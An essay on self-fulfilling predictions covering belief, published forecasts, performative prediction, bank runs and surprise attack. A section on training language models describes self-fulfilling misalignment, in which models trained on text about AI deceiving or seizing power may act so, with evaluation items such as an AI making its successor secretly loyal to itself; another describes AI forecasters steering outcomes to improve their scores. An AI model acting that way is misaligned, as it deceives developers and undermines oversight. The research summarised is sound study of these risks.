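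The practical argument is more troublesome when 0.2 is the only fixed point. If the climber could make himself certain of success, he would cut his chance of falling from 0.2 to 0.1, but his certainty would be mistaken. Suppose there is also a long way around with a 0.05 chance of a fatal fall. A climber with an accurate credence would take it, while one who believes the leap is perfectly safe would jump and face a 0.1 chance of falling. False confidence helps James's climber partly because he has no other way down.

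### False beliefs that buy accuracy

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published cases that challenge epistemic decision theory, which evaluates credences by their expected accuracy. Many of its supporters regard accuracy as the only fundamental aim of belief and try to justify rules such as the Principal Principle as means to it.

In the best-known case, Emily is walking in the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child on the grass is x, each of them will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2. If Emily believes what she sees, each child has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence that any one of them will come out is then 1/2, and her squared errors on the eleven propositions add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can persuade herself that the grass is empty, all ten children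 will come out. She can be certain of that in advance, so her total error is only 1, from denying that the first child is there.

Greaves thinks that epistemic decision theory tells Emily to take this bribe, although doing so seems plainly irrational. Reaber's fixed points don't lead to this result. The child is on the grass whatever Emily believes, so f(x) = 1 for that proposition, and the only fixed point is 1. The case is instead a problem for people who want to derive such rules from the pursuit of accuracy.

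Konek and Levinstein reply that adopting a credence is different from having it. Adopting a credence is an act and is judged by its effects, while the credence itself is judged by how well it fits the world as it is. They illustrate this with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when his list says butter, he has made a mistake in shopping. If the detective then writes "butter", her record is wrong, and she should correct it.

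On one view, an agent is irrational if, given her evidence, she should consider some other set of credences more accurate than her own. If Emily takes the bribe, she knows that all eleven children will be outside, so she should consider it more accurate to be certain that all eleven will be. She is therefore irrational, even though taking the bribe was the best act for someone who cared only about accuracy.

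The same distinction answers the accuracy argument for extreme credences. In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. He would be most accurate if he adopted a credence of 0 or 1. But whatever credence Bob has, he knows that it matches the chance, so he has no reason to think another would be more accurate, and Konek and Levinstein consider any credence rational for him. They permit exactly the fixed points, which are the credences that equal the chance they produce, so if the chance were one minus his credence, only 1/2 would be rational.

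Marxen objects that if rules of belief are means to accuracy, a theory of them can't ignore how adopting a belief affects its accuracy. A car dealer cares about a car's market price, not how it came to have that price, but when choosing between two cars, he should still consider how buying each one would change its price. Konek and Levinstein instead compare belief to choosing a present. Someone who wants to give his partner a present she desires could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her desires, but in the wrong way, because he should have fitted the present to her desires. This comparison describes well how most people think about belief, but it qualifies the original idea that accuracy is all that matters.

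In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue that the bribe doesn't even increase accuracy. Emily's credences in the eleven propositions commit her to credences in every combination of them. After taking the bribe, for example, she is certain that "the first child is on the grass if and only if the second comes out" is false, but it is true. If every combination counts, she is completely right about half of them and completely wrong about the rest, so her average inaccuracy is 0.5. No one with coherent credences can do worse. If she instead believes her eyes, her average is just under 0.25.

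This result applies to bribes that require an agent to become certain of a specific falsehood. Joyce and Weatherson concede that smaller bribes may still be worth taking. If Emily had to lower her credence in a truth from 1/2 to 1/4 to know what all the other children would do, their proof wouldn't rule out taking the bribe.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts that taking the bribe is rational. As Marxen explains, Pettigrew thinks people resist this conclusion because they rely on the rule of thumb that they should believe whatever fits the evidence. Pettigrew thinks this rule works well except in bizarre cases where beliefs affect their own accuracy, but Marxen thinks such cases are common. For example, a man who was certain that he would never use his new toothbrush again would throw it away, which would make his belief true.

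Joyce had proposed another solution in 2018, based on ratifiability. On his view, a more accurate set of credences makes Emily's present ones irrational only if it would still look best once she had adopted it. Taking the bribe fails this test, because Emily would immediately see that she should believe in the first child too. Marxen shows that the test doesn't help Markelle. Once she is certain that she will miss, that certainty looks perfectly accurate, so her credence of 0.7 is still irrational under Joyce's rule. Konek and Levinstein's rule allows her to keep 0.7, but it also allows her to be certain that she will miss.

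## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike the private belief of James's climber, a published forecast may change what other people do. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the mathematics of such forecasts and traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that economists could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the result.

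### Can a published forecast be correct?

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a forecast could still come true after people had read it and reacted. They distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones. Let P be the published figure and R(P) the result once people have responded to it. A correct public forecast is a fixed point of R, where R(P) = P, and at least one exists if R is continuous and bounded. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) recounts their conclusion that the major difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction.

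They studied prices, while Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, studied elections. A forecast there may have a bandwagon effect, drawing voters to the leading candidate, or an underdog effect, drawing them to whoever is behind. Suppose a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote if a poll put her level with her rival, and an underdog effect takes away 1.5 points for every point the poll puts her above 50 and adds 1.5 for every point below. If a pollster publishes 52 percent, she gets 49 and loses. If he publishes 49, she gets 53.5. His forecast comes true if he publishes 50.8 percent, because the underdog effect then takes 1.2 points from her 52.

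Nobody has settled how large these effects are in real elections. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on the strength of both effects.

Simon thought that R would normally be continuous. Votes come in whole numbers, so the result changes in jumps, but if each voter changes her mind at a different published figure, it moves one vote at a time and the best forecast misses by about a vote. Many voters reacting only to who is ahead can cause a much larger jump. Suppose the candidate gets 47 percent if the poll puts her above 50 and 53 percent if it doesn't. Then no published figure is correct, and Reaber advises an honest forecaster to keep quiet. If several figures would come true, he thinks a forecaster who likes the candidate can honestly publish the highest.

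A forecaster may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe her. In the first election, if the underdog effect were half as strong as the pollster assumed, a forecast of 50.8 percent would produce a result of 51.4 percent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

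Palacio-Vera's own model suggests that the difficulty depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same. People revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, the group settles at a level that doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster who can work out that level can publish it without knowing how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, the forecaster needs credibility, because a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private prediction was possible.

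Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who makes many predictions can learn to be accurate without knowing R, and even if R has jumps. The forecaster starts with an algorithm designed to keep forecasts accurate on average against an opponent who sees each one before choosing the outcome. After n rounds of forecasting and observing results, she has used n forecasting rules, and she then picks one of them at random for each new case. The average gap between her forecasts and the results shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, both overall and under any other checks she chose in advance.

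Forecasts can have this kind of accuracy even in the election with no correct forecast. If similar elections came up repeatedly, a pollster could publish 49.9 percent half the time and 50.1 percent the other half. The results would be 53 and 47 percent respectively, which average 50, as his forecasts do. The forecasts would pass a check that treats 49.9 and 50.1 as nearly the same, although each is off by 3.1 points. This might satisfy a hospital that predicts heart disease for thousands of patients, but it is little help to someone forecasting one election.

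### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning can turn out wrong because people act on it. On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections from a computer model of Covid-19, in which simulated people infected one another at home, school, work and elsewhere. One graph showed demand for critical-care beds rising far above the number available, even with milder measures in place. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) reports that Britain changed its strategy at once and within days had adopted almost everything the team recommended. The model may also have led individuals to cut their contacts, though the evidence for this is weaker. Infections and deaths then fell short of the projections, and critics called the model too pessimistic.

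Suppose a warning puts the chance of a disaster at 0.8 if nobody acts and 0.1 if people act. People act, and there is no disaster. That outcome had a probability of 0.9 if the warning was right, and also if it was a false alarm and the chance of disaster was 0.1 whether or not people acted, so it is no evidence either way. If everyone had ignored the warning, the probability of no disaster would have been 0.2 if the warning was right and 0.9 if it was a false alarm, so the same outcome would have counted heavily against the warning.

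The warning should be judged by what would have happened without it. Under the windshield rule, acting on it was worthwhile if 0.7 times the loss exceeded the cost of the measures. Preventing a disaster falsifies the forecast "there will be a disaster", but does not necessarily falsify "there will be a disaster unless people act". Van Basshuysen and colleagues point out that the Imperial projections were conditional in this way, so the model didn't strictly make its own predictions false by lowering the death toll.

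Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* objects that once governments had adopted the measures, nobody could test the scenarios that had justified them. *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases* raises a similar objection to a Canadian study of what would have happened without vaccines and restrictions. The objection is fair against a model that projects only the disaster the policy is meant to prevent. If a model also projects what will happen under the policy people adopt, researchers can test that projection against what happens.

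Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tested projections that several teams had made together. Each round usually had four scenarios, which combined, for example, high or low vaccination with a more or less contagious variant. The researchers kept only the weeks in which a scenario's assumptions had stayed close to reality, about 31 percent of the total, so that any remaining error would come mainly from the models. Even in those weeks, the projected ranges were too narrow. The teams' combined 95 percent ranges contained the true figure about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for a typical single model.

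Such a test gives some reason to trust the same models about scenarios that never happened, but a catastrophic scenario may depend on behavior that nobody has seen. Such a scenario may also be the wrong baseline for judging a warning's effect, because people tend to become more careful as an epidemic gets worse, even without a forecast. A projection in which nobody changes anything therefore exaggerates what the warning achieved. The fair comparison is with what people would have done if they had known about the deaths but had not seen the forecast.

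Misjudging a successful warning can do harm later. British scientific advisers called for a short lockdown in autumn 2020, but the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the spring projections may have been one reason.

*How models change the world and what we should do about it* (LSE COVID-19 blog, 2021) argues that modellers shouldn't build a model to produce the effects they want, although the paper it is based on holds that people should judge models partly by their effects. People disagree about which outcomes are desirable, and a model is supposed to tell them something about the world. Even a forecaster with no view about which outcome is best can have a reason to slant her figures, because slanting them may make them more accurate.

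### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for such problems, called performative prediction. In ordinary machine learning the data don't depend on the model, but in performative prediction, putting a model into use changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two standards for a good model in this setting. A model is performatively stable if its use produces data on which no other model would do better. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data its own use produces.

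The two standards can conflict even for a single forecast. Suppose the chance of some harm is 0.3 + 0.5p when a forecaster publishes the probability p, and that publishing nothing has the same effect as publishing 0. Her penalty is the Brier score, or squared error. If q is the chance of harm, her expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures how far her forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is one half.

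| Forecast published | Chance of harm | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The self-consistent forecast, 0.6, is also stable. If she publishes it many times, the harm occurs 60 percent of the time, so she sees no reason in her records to change it. But she would score better by publishing 1. The harm would then have a chance of only 0.8, so her forecast would be wrong, but the harm would be predictable enough to more than make up for the error. Her expected loss for a forecast p is 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as p rises. If her pay depends on accuracy, she therefore gains by raising her forecast, which makes the harm more likely.

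A forecaster can improve her score in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the forecast to the world as it is, and steering means making the world easier to predict. If she raised her forecast from 0.6 to 1 and the chance of harm stayed at 0.6, her loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. Steering raises the chance to 0.8, which lowers her loss to 0.20.

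Her incentive can also reduce harm. If the chance of harm were 0.1 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.16. Publishing 0 instead would cut her expected loss to 0.10 and halve the chance of harm. Squared error rewards her for making the outcome more predictable, which helps the public only when it makes harm less likely.

The incentive is weaker when forecasting harm makes it less likely. If the chance of harm is 0.6 − 0.5p when she forecasts p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.4. She scores best by exaggerating slightly and forecasting 0.425, which lowers the chance of harm from 0.4 to 0.3875 but improves her expected loss only from 0.24 to about 0.239.

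### Can a better scoring rule help?

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster who can't influence the event gets her best expected score by reporting her true credence. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked whether any such rule still rewards honesty when the forecast influences the event. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points.

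They proved that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases, including ones where the public's response is mild and there is only one fixed point. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast almost never coincides with a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. At a fixed point, a small dishonest change to the forecast barely reduces its accuracy, because the loss is proportional to the square of the change. But the change usually also makes the event slightly more or less predictable, and this effect is proportional to the change itself. The forecaster can therefore nearly always improve her score by moving the forecast a little in one direction.

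For a yes-or-no event under squared error, the best-scoring forecast can be dishonest, but its gap from the true chance is at most the strength of the public's response multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. In the main example the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random responses, the average gap was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

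With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes. In the main example, a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast can lower the best-scoring forecast from 1 to 0.62, where the chance of harm is 0.61. But that rule penalizes a small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily near a forecast of 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule this effective must have very uneven stakes. Using one might mean paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range of forecasts and a few cents in another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

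### Removing the reason to steer

Another remedy is for the forecaster to treat the chance of harm as fixed while she looks for the best forecast. Like the climber, she can repeatedly revise her forecast to match the result, which in the example takes her toward 0.6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out conditions under which retraining a model in this way always reaches a single stable point. The main condition is that the data don't react too strongly to the model. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe a way to train an AI forecaster on the same principle. Their method leaves the forecast's influence on the outcome out of the calculation of how to improve the forecast.

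Such a forecaster is honest but can still do harm. In the example, publishing 0.6 makes the harm twice as likely as it would be if she published nothing. If there are several fixed points, she may end up at a bad one, as the climber could. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing the forecaster hears challenges what she already believes.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, so that events she gives a 50 percent chance happen half the time, and still have the worst possible squared error. This happens if she reports 0.5 every time and the chance of the event always equals her forecast, as it does for the king's advisor. She would always be right if she reported 0 or 1 instead. Perdomo's learning method leads to stable forecasts, not optimal ones, so it may settle on the uninformative 0.5.

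The forecaster could instead predict what would happen if nobody read her forecast. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this for AI systems that answer questions. A random device hides a small share of the answers, and the system earns a score only on those. Nobody sees the hidden answers, so the system can't improve its score by influencing people. In the example, it would answer 0.3.

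This removes the incentive to steer, but the forecast now gives the chance of harm without a forecast. If people read the figure of 0.3, the chance rises to 0.45. They can still use the figure as they would an epidemic warning, as long as they remember what it measures. The method also requires somebody to ignore some forecasts and wait to see what happens. That is easy to arrange for stock prices, but a health ministry would not agree to seal a random selection of pandemic warnings.

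Competition weakens the incentive in a different way. If the public reads the average of 100 forecasts, each forecaster can change the chance of harm by at most half a percentage point, so she has almost nothing to gain from steering. If forecasts are scored by squared error, each forecaster would exaggerate the chance by only about 0.05 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, where the price ends up close to a fixed point if every trader is small.

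Two forecasters can be enough to remove the incentive to make the event more predictable, if each earns only the amount by which she beats the other. Both face the same event, so the loss from unpredictability cancels out, and a forecaster who makes the event more predictable helps her rival as much as herself. Suppose the public reads the average of their forecasts and the first forecaster publishes 0.6. If the second publishes 1, the chance of harm becomes 0.7. The second is then off by 0.3 and the first by 0.1, so the second loses. Her best reply is also 0.6.

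These schemes fail if the forecasters collude, or if one of them stands to gain or lose money from the event itself. Like retraining, they reward any fixed point, however bad it is for the public.

### Training language models on text about AI

A language model can turn a forecast directly into behavior. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. If someone then tells it that it is an AI assistant, it writes what it predicts an AI assistant would write. Much of what people have written about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to predict this behavior from AI might behave the same way. In 2025, the researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what the developers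 intend.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and each trained on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most text about AI by filtering out documents that contained certain words, about 9 percent of the collection. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. AI systems misbehaved under pressure in the third model's artificial documents, while in the fourth's they considered misbehaving and chose not to.

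To measure the results, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the new system faithful to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks. The researchers wrote no documents for these, so they could check whether any effect carried over to new situations. They asked every question in eight formats, swapping the order of the answers, to make sure the results didn't depend on the wording.

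| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misbehavior | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behavior | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behavior had by far the largest effect, and it carried over fully to the textbook questions. The evidence that gloomy text makes models worse is less clear. Adding more of it raised the score by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion, so the loss of gloomy predictions may not be the only cause of the improvement.

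Companies train models further after pretraining before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model then gave misaligned answers 34 percent of the time, and the model trained on stories of good behavior did so 9 percent of the time. But the model that had read extra stories of misbehavior now also gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training. If so, a gloomy forecast about AI that is self-fulfilling after pretraining could become self-defeating after post-training.

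Adding the good stories only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of the benefit. The stories lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave more widely.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tested answers to two-choice questions, which are very different from actions. The models were too small to carry out long tasks, so nobody knows whether one that picks the aligned answer would also behave well with real tools and a real opportunity to misbehave. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers did each run only once, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now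 use heavily.

In the closest later study, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested a different value on a different model. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The resulting model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The comparison is uneven because the first model was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text.

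Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained the models on ordinary, unrelated examples, and report that the advantage had disappeared after 5,000 of them. Elsewhere in the paper they say the gains survived such training, so it is unclear how much weight this result deserves. If the advantage does fade that quickly, the amount of training text may explain why Tice and colleagues got a different result. They trained their models on about 5.5 billion tokens of artificial stories, roughly a thousand times the 5 million used in the animal study.

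## Bank runs and surprise attack: danger from mutual fear

People can create a danger without a published forecast if each of them expects harm from what the others are about to do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) illustrates this with an imaginary bank that is flourishing in 1932. One Wednesday, its president notices workers from two local factories queuing at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. A false rumor has spread that the bank is insolvent. The queue alarms more depositors, who join it, and by Thursday evening their withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

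Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. If a rumor that a bank is about to fail causes a run that ruins it, anyone who spread the rumor can point to the failed bank as proof. Merton was mainly interested in prejudice. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, calling them strikebreakers. Because they were shut out of other jobs, many of those workers then had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike.

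Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that a depositor may be right to join the queue even if she knows that the bank is sound.

### One bank, two outcomes

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical version. A hundred people each deposit $1, and the bank lends the money to projects that double it in two years. If the bank calls in a loan after one year, it gets back only what it lent. After that first year, 25 depositors will need their money, but nobody knows in advance which 25. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and those who wait will share whatever is left after two years.

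If only the 25 withdraw, the bank calls in $32 of loans to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which is about $1.81 for each of the remaining 75. Someone who invested alone would get $1 if she needed the money early and $2 if she didn't. Investing alone pays slightly more on average, but a cautious person prefers the bank because it pays her more if she needs the money early.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Left for each one who waits |
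|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $0 |

A depositor who can wait compares the right-hand column with $1.28. She should wait if she expects 56 or fewer people to withdraw, and withdraw otherwise. If everybody expects only the 25 to withdraw, only they do. If everybody expects a run, everybody tries to withdraw, and the bank can pay only 78 people in full. Joining the queue then gives her a 78 percent chance of $1.28, and waiting gives her nothing. Knowing that every loan is good doesn't help her once the bank has had to call them all in. Both outcomes are fixed points, and the tipping point between them is unstable, like the climber's middle fixed point.

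The bank is vulnerable to runs because of the service it provides, which is paying more than $1 for early withdrawals. If it paid only $1, anyone who waited would get $2 no matter how many people withdrew, so nobody would have a reason to run. But then depositors could do just as well by investing on their own.

The model doesn't determine which outcome will occur. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that almost anything all depositors observe could start a run, such as a poor earnings report or trouble at another bank. A newspaper story could start one even if many readers knew it was wrong, because each might expect the others to act on it. Diamond adds that it once made sense for a bank to have a large lobby, so that passers-by wouldn't see a queue in the street.

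The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the Diamond-Dybvig model is logically consistent but unrealistic. In Marginal Revolution's *My criticism of the Diamond-Dybvig model* (2022), he writes that virtually all the runs he knows of came from insolvency, and nineteenth-century depositors seem to have run on the right banks.

### How slight doubts can leave only one outcome

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) trace the two outcomes to the models' simplifying assumption that everyone knows exactly how strong the bank is and is certain what everyone else will do. Their simplest example, adapted here to a bank, drops that assumption. Let θ be the bank's strength. A depositor who withdraws gains 0, and one who waits gains θ minus the fraction of other depositors who withdraw. If θ is above 1, she should wait whatever the others do, and if it is below 0, she should withdraw whatever they do. If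 θ is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its value, both outcomes are possible.

Now suppose each depositor has only her own estimate of θ to go on, with a typical error of 0.1. Anyone whose estimate is below 0 withdraws. A depositor whose estimate is 0 thinks that about half of the others have lower estimates and will withdraw, so she expects to lose 0.5 by waiting. She therefore withdraws, and so does anyone with a slightly higher estimate, up to 0.15. Depositors just above 0.15 then have the same worry, which raises the cutoff to 0.25, then 0.31, and eventually 0.5. The same reasoning, starting from high estimates, shows that depositors above 0.85 should wait, then those above 0.75, and so on down to 0.5. The only possible outcome is that depositors wait if their estimates are above 0.5 and withdraw if they are below it. The cutoff is the same however small the errors are.

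A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether it is high or low compared with other people's, so she should treat every share of withdrawals from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average share is one half, so the cutoff is one half, the strength the bank needs for waiting to be worthwhile.

Morris and Shin describe how Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied this method to Diamond and Dybvig's bank, with depositors unsure how much its loans will earn. Suppose, for simplicity, that depositors care only about their average return in dollars, and that they would all wait if the loans earned enough. With Diamond's figures, a depositor at the cutoff thinks that anywhere from none to all of the 75 patient depositors may withdraw. Averaged over these cases, withdrawing is worth about $1.24, and waiting is worth about 45 cents for each dollar that a $1 loan pays back. She should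 wait only if each dollar lent will pay back at least $2.77. Diamond's bank gets back $2, so it would suffer a run. If it promised $1.10 for early withdrawals instead of $1.28, it would need to get back only about $1.60 and would be safe, but it would protect people less well against needing their money early.

This weakens Cowen's objection. If only the 25 withdrew, everyone else would do better to wait as long as the bank got back more than $1.41 for each dollar it lent. A bank that gets back between $1.41 and $2.77 per dollar fails only because its depositors fear one another. But it is weaker than the banks that survive, so a historian would find, as Cowen does, that the runs had hit weak banks.

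The argument for a single outcome fails if depositors share public information that is too precise compared with their private estimates. In the simple example, suppose depositors also see a public estimate with a typical error of 0.2. There is still only one outcome if their private errors are about 0.1, but there can be several if those errors are about 0.2. Public news affects depositors more than its content alone would justify because each depositor also learns from it what the others have heard. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets react strongly when central bankers state the obvious.

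Laboratory experiments support parts of both theories. Rodney Garratt and Todd Keister (2009) had volunteers choose whether to leave money in a small experimental bank. Runs were rare when the volunteers knew how many of them would be forced to withdraw, but common when that number was uncertain and they had several chances to withdraw. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004) tested Morris and Shin's reasoning with a game about attacks on a currency. Most players used a cutoff, as the theory predicts. But the theory also implies that behavior should be less predictable when everyone sees the same figure, and it was about as predictable then as when each player saw a slightly different one. The stakes in both experiments were much smaller than in a real bank run or currency attack.

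### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. The next day depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on March 10. Banking Dive calculated that the two amounts together equaled 81 percent of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

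The bank could not have borrowed enough to survive the run. Barr (2025), who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve at the time, says in *Managing Financial Crises* that the bank had arranged collateral worth only a little over $5 billion for emergency loans, while it held more than $150 billion of uninsured deposits.

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* compares it with earlier runs.

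| Bank | Start of run | Deposits insured | Deposits withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 day |

The St. Louis Fed puts more weight on how similar and well connected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were than on online banking in explaining the speed of the run. Many shared the same investors, so a depositor who heard a warning could be fairly sure that the others had heard it too. There is little evidence that technology slowed depositors down in 1984 or 2008, which weakens the case for online banking as the explanation.

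Unlike Merton's sound bank, this one had real losses. But they had been building up for a year, and the bank's share price was fairly stable until the announcement. The losses made the bank vulnerable, but mutual fear better explains why depositors withdrew a quarter of their money in one day, since a depositor worried only about bad bonds had less reason to hurry.

A study by the FDIC (2026), which insures US deposits, examined individual transactions at Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed in spring 2023. Banking Dive reports that depositors with no more than the insured $250,000 generally didn't run, while the very largest depositors were the most likely to. This is consistent with insurance stopping people from worrying about what others will do. But insured depositors also had no need to worry about the bonds, so the comparison can't separate the two fears.

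On March 12, the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve offered other banks one-year loans against their bonds at face value, so they wouldn't have to sell the bonds at a loss. Barr reports that the worst of the withdrawals from other banks had eased by the end of the month. But depositors kept moving money out of the two guaranteed banks, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*, so the guarantee didn't remove every reason to withdraw.

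### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Merton mentions war as another example. Two nations that believe war is inevitable each treat the other's defensive measures as offensive and arm in response, until war breaks out. Schelling analysed a faster version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which he called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

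For two nuclear powers, the question is how much a small chance of real hostility grows once each side allows for the other's fear. Suppose neither knows what sort of government it faces. Ten percent of possible governments would attack regardless and 10 percent never would. The other 80 percent attack if they think the chance of being attacked exceeds some threshold, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If q is the feared chance of attack, the share of governments that attack is

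0.1 + 0.8q.

Suppose each side fears only the hostile 10 percent, so q = 0.1. Another 8 percent have thresholds below 0.1 and would also attack, which brings the share to 18 percent. Fear of that 18 percent raises the share to 24.4 percent, then to 29.5 percent, and so on until it settles at q = 0.5, the solution to q = 0.1 + 0.8q. This is five times the hostile share. Four out of five attackers are then acting out of fear, and their estimate of the danger is correct. If the two governments choose independently, the chance that neither attacks is only 25 percent, compared with 81 percent if only hostile governments attacked.

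Unlike the bank run, this system has only one fixed point. A reassuring speech might stop a bank run, because there is no run if depositors expect none. If a speech persuaded both sides here that the danger was 10 percent, 18 percent of governments would still attack, and fear would climb back to 50 percent.

The result also depends heavily on the governments that never attack. If they became as nervous as the rest, the share attacking would be 0.1 + 0.9q, which settles only at 1, where every government attacks. The same would happen even if only one government in a thousand were hostile.

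### When talk can help

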